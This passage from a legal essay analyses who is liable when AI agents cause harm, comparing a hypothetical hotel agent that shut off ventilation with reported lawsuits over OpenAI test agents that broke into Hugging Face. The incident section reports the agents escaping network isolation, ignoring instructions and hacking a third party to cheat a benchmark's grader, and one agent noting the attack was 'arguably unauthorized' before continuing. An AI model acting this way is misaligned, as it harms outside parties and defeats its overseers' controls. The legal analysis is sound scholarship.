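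The Parliament remains divided. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but a fine would not pay the hotel guest's medical bills.

### The case for strict liability

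Economists often argue that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. Haykel thinks this will often be the developer, who controls the system's design and safety measures, while users usually lack technical expertise. The argument applies well to the ventilation, since the developer could have left the fans on their old timetable at no cost. It applies less well to the leaking boiler, because the chain was in a better position to repair it.

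Strict liability could also correct for the difficulty of proving negligence. At the higher risk assumed earlier, the $40,000 ventilation minimum would prevent expected losses of $225,000. A developer that expected to pay for all those losses would install it. But if injured guests could prove negligence only 10% of the time, the minimum would save the developer $22,500, and leaving it out would be cheaper. Installing it would save the developer money only if guests won more than about 18% of the time.

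Strict liability also gives a developer less reason to avoid a hazard review, because the review could prevent an accident that the developer would have to pay for anyway.

These advantages depend on how much the guest still has to prove. Under the American risk-utility test, the guest may have to pay experts to redesign the agent, which could be as hard as proving negligence. The European rules on evidence may therefore help the guest more than not having to prove fault does.

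### Innovation and unpredictable costs

The main objection is that strict liability will keep useful products off the market. The developer of a hotel agent that saves energy would pay for any injuries the agent causes, even though some of its benefits, such as reduced pollution, go to other people. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament quoted by Stanciuc, complained that the Greens and Socialists were "screaming for more regulation".

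The expected cost may be smaller than the objection suggests. With the ventilation minimum in place, the higher-risk example leaves an expected loss of $25,000 over 50 hotel-years, or $500 per hotel each year. The developer could add that to its price. If the chain refused to pay it, the agent's savings would not be much greater than its costs, and there would be little reason to make guests bear the difference. The European Union's legislators expect the new rules to encourage the use of AI by protecting injured people and giving businesses more certainty.

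An average of $500 a year is less reassuring to a small developer facing a single $5 million claim. The developer would need insurance, and insurers have little experience with agents. Insurers also prefer accidents that happen independently. If thousands of buildings used the same model, one bad update could turn off the ventilation in all of them on the same night. The directive prohibits financial caps on liability, so the total loss could be very large.

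This is a serious objection for a company whose software runs in thousands of buildings, but less so for one that serves ten hotels. Developers can reduce the danger by installing an update in a few buildings first. The directive also limits their exposure, because the right to compensation normally expires 10 years after release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

A compensation fund could pay the guest without a dispute over fault or defects. Haykel includes such schemes among the main alternatives to liability. But if every developer contributed the same amount, a firm that built in a minimum ventilation level would pay as much as one that did not. Contributions would have to reflect each agent's risk, and setting them would require much of the information that courts find hard to obtain.

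Supporters of strict liability often compare AI with ordinary goods. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, told colleagues that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", according to Stanciuc. The comparison is a fair argument about who should pay, but it makes the hotel guest's claim look easier than it is. An exploding charger is obviously defective, whereas the guest would have to persuade a court that an agent built to save energy was defective because it switched off a fan.

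## Whether the system's autonomy or the lack of intent excuses the developer

Because the agent switched off the hotel's fans, rather than anyone at the firm that developed it, the developer can make two arguments. The first, about causation, is that the agent's own choice came between the developer's work and the guest's injury. The second, about state of mind, is that nobody at the firm wanted the fans off or knew that they were off.

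The system's autonomy and the developer's lack of intent are separate arguments, though people often confuse them. The autonomy argument concerns causation, which every claim the guest could bring requires. Intent and knowledge matter for most crimes and some civil claims, but not for ordinary negligence or strict product liability.

### Intervening causes

Even if the guest would have been unharmed had the developer been careful, the developer can argue that a later event was the real cause. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause. If it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability, American lawyers call it a superseding cause, and English lawyers say it broke the chain of causation.

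The standard example is a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult. Suppose an engineer fired by the hotel chain logged in to the building controls and stopped the ventilation to hurt someone. A court could well treat the engineer as the cause of the poisoning, even if a minimum fan speed would have prevented it.

Such acts don't always break the chain. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, an English institution for young offenders, escaped from an island at night after the officers in charge had allegedly gone to bed. The boys took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the owner of the damaged yacht could sue the Home Office, because an escape by boat was the very risk the officers should have guarded against. Similarly, under the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if a defendant's conduct was careless because someone else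 was likely to act in a certain way, the defendant stays liable when that act happens, even if it is a crime.

### Why an agent's act differs from a free human act

The boys on the island had purposes of their own, whereas the hotel agent stopped the fans to meet an energy target that the chain had written and the developer had built into the system. In that respect the agent is more like cattle that wander through an open gate. A court will still ask who left the gate open, even though the cattle chose which road to take.

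Courts also have a practical reason to treat a free adult differently from an agent. The guest can sue the dismissed engineer if a court decides that the engineer caused the poisoning, but would have nobody to sue if the court decided that the agent caused it, because the agent has no legal personality and no money.

The autonomy argument would probably fail even if a court treated the agent as a free adult. The developer was careless because an agent with an energy target was likely to turn equipment off. The Restatement's rule covers that situation, and the officers on the island were in much the same position.

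Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who deliberately use an agent to break into computers. The law firm expects courts to see the agent as a tool, not an intervening actor. That case is easy because the user wanted the break-in. The conclusion is less useful for the hotel guest's case, because nobody directed the agent to stop the fans.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think that an AI system's autonomy gives its developer some protection from liability. They argue that tort law is designed for harm caused either by a tool that a person controls or by a person who can be held responsible, and that a modern agent is neither. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They argue that the user isn't liable because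 the request was too general, and that the developer can point to the agent's many lawful uses.

Much of the difficulty in that example comes from copyright law, which in their account requires a deliberate act of copying or, for indirect liability, knowledge or a right to supervise. The hotel guest's negligence claim does not require any of these.

The causation argument still has some force when the agent's act was of a wholly unexpected kind. A freak natural event can break the chain of causation even though it has no will, and so could a freak act by a machine. But the developer then avoids liability because the act was unforeseeable, not because the agent was autonomous.

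### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has put much of this reasoning into a statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, covers claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the hotel case, the rule would bind the model maker, the application developer and the chain.

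The legislature was acting pre-emptively, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators on the bill, found no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

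The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text expressly allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

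The boundary between the barred defence and the permitted evidence will need working out. Applied to the hotel, the section would probably have these effects:

| The developer's argument | Likely effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to stop the fans, so the developer is not liable | Barred |
| So much gas leaked that the guest would have fallen ill with the fans running | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
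| No reasonable developer would have expected an agent to stop ventilation | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The chain knew the boiler was leaking and told nobody | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| Nobody can predict what a language model will do | Doubtful |

The last argument is hard to classify because it can mean two things. A developer who means that engineers did not know of this particular danger is arguing about foreseeability, while one who means that agents in general act independently is restating the barred defence. A judge might let an expert explain how the agent worked and then tell the jury that its independence does not excuse the developer.

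A jury can't assign a share of the fault to the agent either. California juries can divide fault among several parties, but the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity", and the agent is not a legal person. Assigning it 40% of the fault would also restore most of the barred defence.

The developer originally argued that the specification did not forbid the shut-off and that the agent chose it. In California the developer can no longer rely on the second argument. It can still show the jury the four-line specification to argue that the danger was hard to foresee or that the chain should have mentioned ventilation. But because the developer cannot attribute the choice to stop the fans to either the specification or the agent, its own decision to let an agent choose remains at issue.

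The section doesn't create a new claim, so the guest must still prove negligence or a defective product. Alston & Bird notes that the section also leaves federal criminal law unchanged.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face case is a real test of both arguments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to find a way to cheat on their test. OpenAI was in effect its own client, since it chose the task, set the limits and ran the agents.

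The test was ExploitGym, a published benchmark of how well AI systems can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the test prompts models to pursue advanced attacks because the company wanted to measure the limits of their abilities. The agents' specification therefore required hacking, but only of the software in the task.

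#### Which limits OpenAI set

OpenAI allowed the agents no internet access beyond a controlled route for installing software packages, and it meant each agent to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices and found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

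Other safeguards were missing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off three kinds of protection:

- the filters that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking;
- the instructions and control software that surround the version customers use;
- the automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it was already running on much of its other internal work.

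OpenAI left the filters off because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which would not have changed the score. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

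#### Forbidden, rewarded or left open

The instruction about method ruled out stealing information from another company to beat the test, and the network limits were meant to make such theft impossible. So the specification forbade the break-in, even though none of these accounts mentions a rule such as "do not attack third parties".

One outside commentator reached much the same view from less evidence. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes the benchmark's standard prompt, which rejects solutions that rely on an unrelated flaw. The commentator could not tell whether OpenAI had changed that prompt, but found it hard to see how the agents could have been following instructions.

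At the same time, OpenAI found that its training had reinforced this sort of conduct, and that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The test's scoring was also looser than its instructions, because OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check how an agent had found its answer. Most of the agents on the message board therefore already had an answer that would have passed. They predicted that the grader would check how they had found it and kept looking for a way round that check, but breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

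Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A system given a target it cannot reach honestly is under pressure to break its limits, much as it would be if a 15% energy saving could come only from the fans.

The Hugging Face agents therefore broke a limit, while the hotel agent stayed within all of its limits. Because OpenAI had forbidden the act, it can more easily show that it didn't intend it. But cutting its agents off from the internet shows that it had thought about what they might do there, so it can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. The hotel developer has no written prohibition to help show a lack of intent, but it can more easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since no document shows that it had thought about ventilation.

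#### What OpenAI knew beforehand

A claimant would also rely on several earlier warnings. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the paper introducing ExploitGym, published in May 2026 with OpenAI staff among its 16 authors, had already reported that agents went beyond the flaw they were assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different flaw.

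OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. It says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating with one another, and the company resumed testing a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

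This is strong evidence that a break-in of some kind was foreseeable, but weaker evidence that anyone knew one was happening in July. The difference matters a great deal in the lawsuits.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

#### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, filed the first suit on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents, and is not asking for damages.

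LASST sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful or unfair business practices. To show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, LASST relies mainly on the state's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or "cause[d]" others to access them.

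LASST uses section 1714.46 to answer the objection that the agents did the hacking. It argues that OpenAI is responsible because it developed and deployed them. But that section deals with who caused the harm and doesn't establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which section 502 also requires. LASST seems to have anticipated this. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's separate claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair doesn't depend on section 502, so it could survive even if the knowledge argument failed.

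LASST also has to show that it was injured itself. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, although LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it the obvious potential plaintiff. LASST says that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing their other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law over diverted staff time, so long as it didn't spend that time on the lawsuit. OpenAI, which called the suit "completely without merit", could still argue that hours spent on briefings are not harm that its agents "caused" to LASST in the sense of section 1714.46.

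#### The State of California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or rights. It also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

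In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing protections during testing and ignoring signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped.

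California avoids LASST's main difficulty because it doesn't have to show that anyone knew about the break-in. The state also uses the word "knowingly", but applies it to developing and testing powerful models without certain safeguards, which OpenAI's staff certainly did. A lawyer for the hotel guest could likewise focus on the decision to release an agent that controlled the fans and had no minimum airflow.

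OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the steps the company says it has taken since, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents, which makes the complaint of unfair treatment understandable, but a common practice can still be careless. Later improvements don't excuse earlier testing either, though they may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary.

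Press reports up to mid-November mention no ruling in either case. Both complaints contain allegations that a court has yet to test.

### What "intentionally", "knowingly" and "recklessly" mean

Criminal law usually asks what was in the defendant's mind. Just Security, an online legal journal, explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted "knowingly". That means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if the defendant didn't know it was against the law. Exact definitions vary between statutes, but four levels of fault are common:

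| State of mind | Usual meaning | What it could look like in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person aims at the act or the result | The developer wanted to make guests ill |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result | Engineers saw that the fans were off and that gas was reaching the bedrooms |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | The team discussed boiler fumes and released the agent without a safeguard |
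| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | Nobody thought of air quality, although a competent firm would have |

On the facts assumed so far, the hotel developer was at most negligent. It never knew of the danger, so it could not have knowingly taken the risk. This is why its ignorance is a much stronger defence to a criminal charge than to the guest's claim.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning that it was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had been wilfully blind to the patent. Under the Court's test, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

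A developer that never thought of carbon monoxide meets neither requirement, but one whose engineer wrote "let's not ask about the boilers" might meet both. LASST will need something closer to the engineer's note, such as evidence that OpenAI's staff thought their agents were probably breaking into other companies' systems and chose not to check. Leaving monitoring off would count only if OpenAI did it to avoid finding out, and the company's account suggests it was an oversight.

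#### When different employees know different things

Companies have no minds, so courts look for intent in the people who work for them. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that an American corporation can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, but that this depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, which an AI agent can't supply.

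According to OpenAI's account, one team saw forbidden internet access in May, on-call staff saw an alert in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July problem did not grasp its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what a bank's various employees knew. A prosecutor could make the same argument against OpenAI, but it is harder to combine employees' innocent intentions into a guilty one than to combine what they knew.

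### The American computer-crime statute

The main federal law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has decided how to measure intent under the Act when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Its main offences have different mental elements:

- accessing a computer *intentionally* and without authorisation, and obtaining information;
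- *knowingly* sending code or commands, and *intentionally* causing damage by doing so;
- *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, and *recklessly* causing damage as a result.

Cohen and colleagues focus on the last offence. They think a prosecutor could plausibly argue that a company was reckless if it turned off safeguards, told a powerful model to exploit software, and left the model with some connection to outside networks. People who suffer damage from a violation can also sue for compensation, so the same argument could support a civil claim.

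The argument is incomplete because "recklessly" in that offence describes how the defendant caused the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. OpenAI did want its agents to break into software, but only the test software, which they had permission to attack.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't settle whether a developer is liable for access it didn't intend. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. He had meant the program to enter other people's machines but not to damage them, and the court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent out a software update that allegedly damaged its customers' cars, though it hadn't wanted the damage. OpenAI can say that it meant neither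 the access nor the damage.

A developer's position changes once it knows what its agent is doing. Alston & Bird discusses *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, in which Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI-powered browser kept entering customers' accounts, with the customers' consent, after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Nobody at Perplexity directed each visit, but the company knew the visits were continuing. Similarly, if the hotel developer had received a complaint about stuffy air, checked the log and left the fans off, it could no longer claim that it didn't know.

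#### Vague instructions

Alston & Bird also considers a user who gives a powerful agent a vague goal, which the agent pursues by breaking into a computer. The firm suggests that a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to satisfy the Act's requirement of knowledge or intent. This would stretch the statute a long way, because a defendant may be unaware of something a reasonable person would have expected. If foreseeability were enough, a defendant could be convicted for carelessness under a statute that requires knowledge.

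The firm thinks the hardest case is one in which neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the agent's act. It thinks criminal intent would then be hard to prove, unless the company had ignored warnings, disabled controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions. OpenAI ran its test with some safeguards off and after several warnings, so it can't simply argue that no one could have anticipated the act. But those facts point to recklessness more than to intention.

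#### English law

The main English offence, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, also requires the defendant to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the legislation and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm to computers should be a crime. Such an offence would avoid the problem in the American statute because it would apply to the company's decision to release the system rather than to the break-in.

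### The views of prosecutors and former officials

American officials have given mixed signals about prosecution. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But in September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue those who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, a company that lost control of a test would be an unlikely target. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

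In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) asked several lawyers about the incidents. Michael Zweiback, a former head of a cybercrime section in the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. Sid Mody, another former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the law could go "a bunch of different ways".

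Zweiback and Raj may disagree less than they seem to. Zweiback was talking about recklessness and Raj about intention. Both could be right about OpenAI if its testing was reckless but the statute required intentional access.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew it could. Nelson wasn't sure the models were quite like that. The comparison suits civil liability, where the owner's duty to lock the cage is central, but it doesn't show that the owner is guilty of a crime that requires an intention to attack.

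### Crimes that do not require intent

If the hotel guest had died, a prosecutor wouldn't need a hacking statute. Many countries punish people who cause death by serious carelessness, as the Greek court did after the deaths of the two children on Corfu. In England, gross negligence manslaughter requires a very bad breach of a duty of care that created a serious and obvious risk of death.

Ignorance can help a defendant more in a manslaughter case than in a civil one. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, as her duty required, and so missed signs of a condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction, holding that a court must judge the risk from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed.

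That reasoning could protect an engineer at the hotel developer who never asked about boilers. The guest's negligence claim would centre on the failure to do a hazard review, but a criminal court would ask whether the danger of death was obvious without one. It might have been obvious if the engineer knew that a fuel-burning boiler stood beside the bedrooms. The Court of Appeal recognised that its rule might seem to favour people who don't look for risks, but thought that a wider rule would turn too many professional mistakes into crimes.

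Liability for recklessness creates a similar incentive. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards and the risks they considered, because a careful record can rebut a charge of recklessness. But a record of a danger that the company did nothing about would be evidence against the company, just as an ignored hazard review would be in a negligence claim.

A developer's state of mind can also affect how much it pays in a civil case. A California jury can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A developer that never thought about ventilation would probably pay only compensation, but one whose managers had read a warning about it and released the agent anyway could owe much more.

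### Reading culpability from the system's design

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way round the missing human intent. Courts would examine how an AI system works and use the results as evidence about the people who made and ran it. They call the approach "Operational Agency", and it looks at three features:

- Goal-directedness, meaning what the system works towards, stands in for intent.
- Predictive processing, meaning how the system anticipates what will happen, stands in for foresight.
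- Safety architecture, meaning the limits and checks around the system, stands in for the standard of care.

A court would then draw a graph of how the developers, users and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the people and companies. The AI system would not become a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to older legal fictions. Roman law, for example, gave slaves no legal personality but made masters liable for some of their slaves' business dealings, within limits that depended on what the master had authorised.

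In the hotel case, the agent's goal was to lower energy use, and it couldn't predict a poisoning because it had no carbon monoxide readings. This suggests that neither the agent nor anyone behind it was aiming to cause harm. The agent had limits on temperature and fire alarms but none on airflow, which is evidence that the developer was careless. These conclusions are sensible, but a court would reach them in an ordinary negligence claim without a new framework.

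The framework would make more difference in the Hugging Face case, because some of the agents recorded their reasoning. OpenAI published a passage in which one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. If a court substituted the agent's reasoning for OpenAI's, the company might appear to have known that the access was unauthorised, even though no employee read the passage at the time. Raj's doubt applies here, because he expects that even an agent's intentional act would be "pretty hard to attribute" to the company.

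Mukherjee and Chang could answer that the framework is meant to help a court look past the agent's reasoning to the human decisions behind it. That answer works well for safety architecture, because somebody at OpenAI decided which monitors to run and somebody at the hotel developer decided what the agent could switch off. It works less well for goals, because a trained system can acquire aims that its makers never chose. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its training had reinforced elaborate cheating. That is a reason to call the company negligent for not checking its training more closely, or reckless if it had been warned, but it isn't evidence that anyone there wanted to break into Hugging Face.

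## How the developer and the client share the loss

Suppose the poisoned guest has a good claim worth $5 million. The developer and the hotel chain will argue about which of them should pay, starting with their contract. The developer could lose that argument even though its agent met all four lines of the specification.

### Meeting the specification but breaking the contract

A contract for a commissioned system can contain three kinds of promise:

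- Conformity: the system will match the specification.
- Reasonable skill and care: the developer will work as competently as others in its trade.
- Fitness for purpose: the system will be suitable for the client's intended use.

To check conformity, a court compares the agent with the specification. To assess skill and care, it looks at how the developer worked, so skipping a hazard review could be a breach even if the agent passes every test in the specification. Whether the developer kept a promise of fitness for purpose depends only on the result. A developer that took every reasonable precaution still breaks that promise if its agent is unsuitable for buildings where people sleep.

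The contract doesn't have to spell out all three. English law normally adds a duty of reasonable care and skill to a contract for services, but it is less clear when the law adds a promise of fitness for purpose to a contract for software. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), flawed software led a council to set a local tax too low. One appeal judge thought the law would imply a promise of reasonable fitness, even though software alone was not "goods".

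When a client specifies something in detail, the contract may leave no room for an implied promise about it. In *Lynch v Thorne* (1956), a builder put up a nine-inch brick wall exactly as the contract required, and rain came through it. The buyer lost because the contract had specified the wall. The hotel chain specified nothing about the fans, so it has a better argument than the house buyer did.

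### The wind farm foundations

The UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017) is the leading English case on following a specification that turns out to be wrong. In 2006 the energy company E.ON invited bids to build the foundations of two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth, between England and Scotland. Under its technical requirements, the contractor had to follow J101, an international standard for offshore turbines. One value in a J101 formula was wrong by a factor of about ten, so anyone who used the formula greatly overestimated the foundations' strength.

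MT Højgaard won the contract, used the formula, and had installed all the foundations by February 2009. Fenwick Elliott's *Design obligations* adds that DNV, which published the standard, certified the foundations as compliant and in September 2009 told the industry about the error. The foundations failed soon after the project's completion, and repairs cost €26.25 million.

The contract contained all three kinds of promise, as HSF Kramer's *Contractors liability for design* (2017) sets out. Højgaard had used reasonable skill and care, and had followed J101. But under one sentence in the technical requirements, the design also had to ensure a lifetime of 20 years. The Court of Appeal thought this was "too slender a thread" on which to hang a guarantee. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held Højgaard liable.

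The Supreme Court explained that a contractor who promises a result generally takes the risk that the customer's chosen design can't deliver it. Where a contract sets two standards, the contractor must meet the stricter one. E.ON also described its requirements as a minimum and made Højgaard responsible for identifying where the work needed something more rigorous. HSF Kramer notes that the result would have been the same without that wording. The court relied partly on *Cammell Laird v Manganese Bronze* (1934). Under that case, according to RPC's *Supreme Court decision on conflicting contractual standards*, a contractor is bound by its bargain even if the result proves unexpectedly difficult or impossible to achieve.

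If the developer had promised anywhere in the hotel contract, even in an appendix, that the agent would be safe for use in occupied hotels, it would be in Højgaard's position. It would be liable to the chain for breaking that promise, no matter how careful it had been or how closely it had followed the four lines.

The four lines contain no such promise. The chain might argue that turning the ventilation off all night breaches the line requiring the agent to "control heating and ventilation", but a thermostat controls heating partly by turning it off. E.ON won because its sentence about 20 years was clear, and this line sets no clear requirement for air quality.

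### The dry dock and the sewer

The developer would rather rely on the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans required him to move part of it and specified the new section's size, materials and position. He followed the plans exactly. About a year later, during heavy rain and a high tide, the sewer burst and flooded the excavation.

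The cause was a dam in a connecting sewer, which neither side had known about. The officials knew the sewers had overflowed before, but they hadn't told Spearin. Repairing the sewer would have cost about $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work until the government made the sewers safe or accepted responsibility for them, and the government cancelled the contract. The court upheld an award of $141,180.86 to Spearin.

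By prescribing the sewer, the government had implicitly promised that it would be adequate. General clauses requiring Spearin, the contractor, to visit the site and check the plans didn't cancel that promise. He had to check the plans for discrepancies but did not have to judge whether the sewer they described would work.

American courts apply this rule to design specifications, which set out how to do the work, but not to performance specifications, which set a result and leave the method to the contractor. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in a dispute over the outer walls of a federal courthouse described by ConstructionRisk, a newsletter for the building industry. The government argued that its drawings were only diagrams and that the contractor had to do whatever would meet the performance targets. But the contract called the drawing details "requirements", which left little discretion,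 so the contractor recovered the cost of its redesign.

The rule is also American, and English law differs. In *Thorn v London Corporation* (1876), a contractor rebuilding Blackfriars Bridge found that part of the engineer's design was useless and had to do the work another way. The House of Lords held that the client had not implicitly promised that its plans would work. An English developer therefore starts in a weaker position than an American one.

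### Which case the four lines resemble

*Spearin* gives the hotel developer little help with the fans. The chain asked for a 15% saving without saying how to achieve it, so that line is a performance specification. The US Supreme Court said that the risk of the existing sewers proving inadequate "might have rested upon Spearin" if the contract had not covered moving the sewer, just as the chain's contract did not cover how to run the fans.

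The developer could rely on *Spearin* for anything the chain did prescribe. If a frail guest had become ill because the room was 19°C, the developer could argue that the chain chose the temperature.

The developer might also argue that a client who lists limits implicitly promises that the list is complete. That stretches the case too far, because the government had designed a whole section of sewer, and the chain's two limits are not a design. The argument would be much stronger if the chain had written that its engineers had identified every safety limit the agent needed.

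*Højgaard* doesn't fit perfectly either, because the developer made no clear promise about the air. An incomplete list of constraints falls between the two cases, so the implied promises matter more. The chain's best claim is that a developer using reasonable skill and care would have noticed the gap and asked about it.

The boiler is a separate matter because the chain owned it and the developer had no part in maintaining it. If the chain knew that the boiler leaked and said nothing, it would be like the officials who knew about the overflowing sewers, and a court would have good reason to leave the chain with much of the loss.

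### The duty to warn the client

A contractor's duty of skill and care can require it to speak up about the client's own instructions. In *Plant Construction v Clive Adams Associates* (2000), an engineer at Ford told a subcontractor how to prop up a roof during building work. The props were obviously inadequate, but the subcontractor used them and the roof collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the subcontractor should have warned of the danger, even though it had followed instructions. The court did not decide what a contractor must do when, like the hotel developer, it should have noticed a danger but didn't.

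American law also limits what a contractor must look for. In the courthouse dispute, the government argued the contractor should have asked about defects in the drawings before bidding. The board hearing the case replied that a contractor need not "become an amateur structural engineer" and hunt for hidden flaws. By the same reasoning, the hotel developer didn't have to inspect the chain's boilers. But its job did include asking about the fans, because it was a specialist in what its own agent could switch off.

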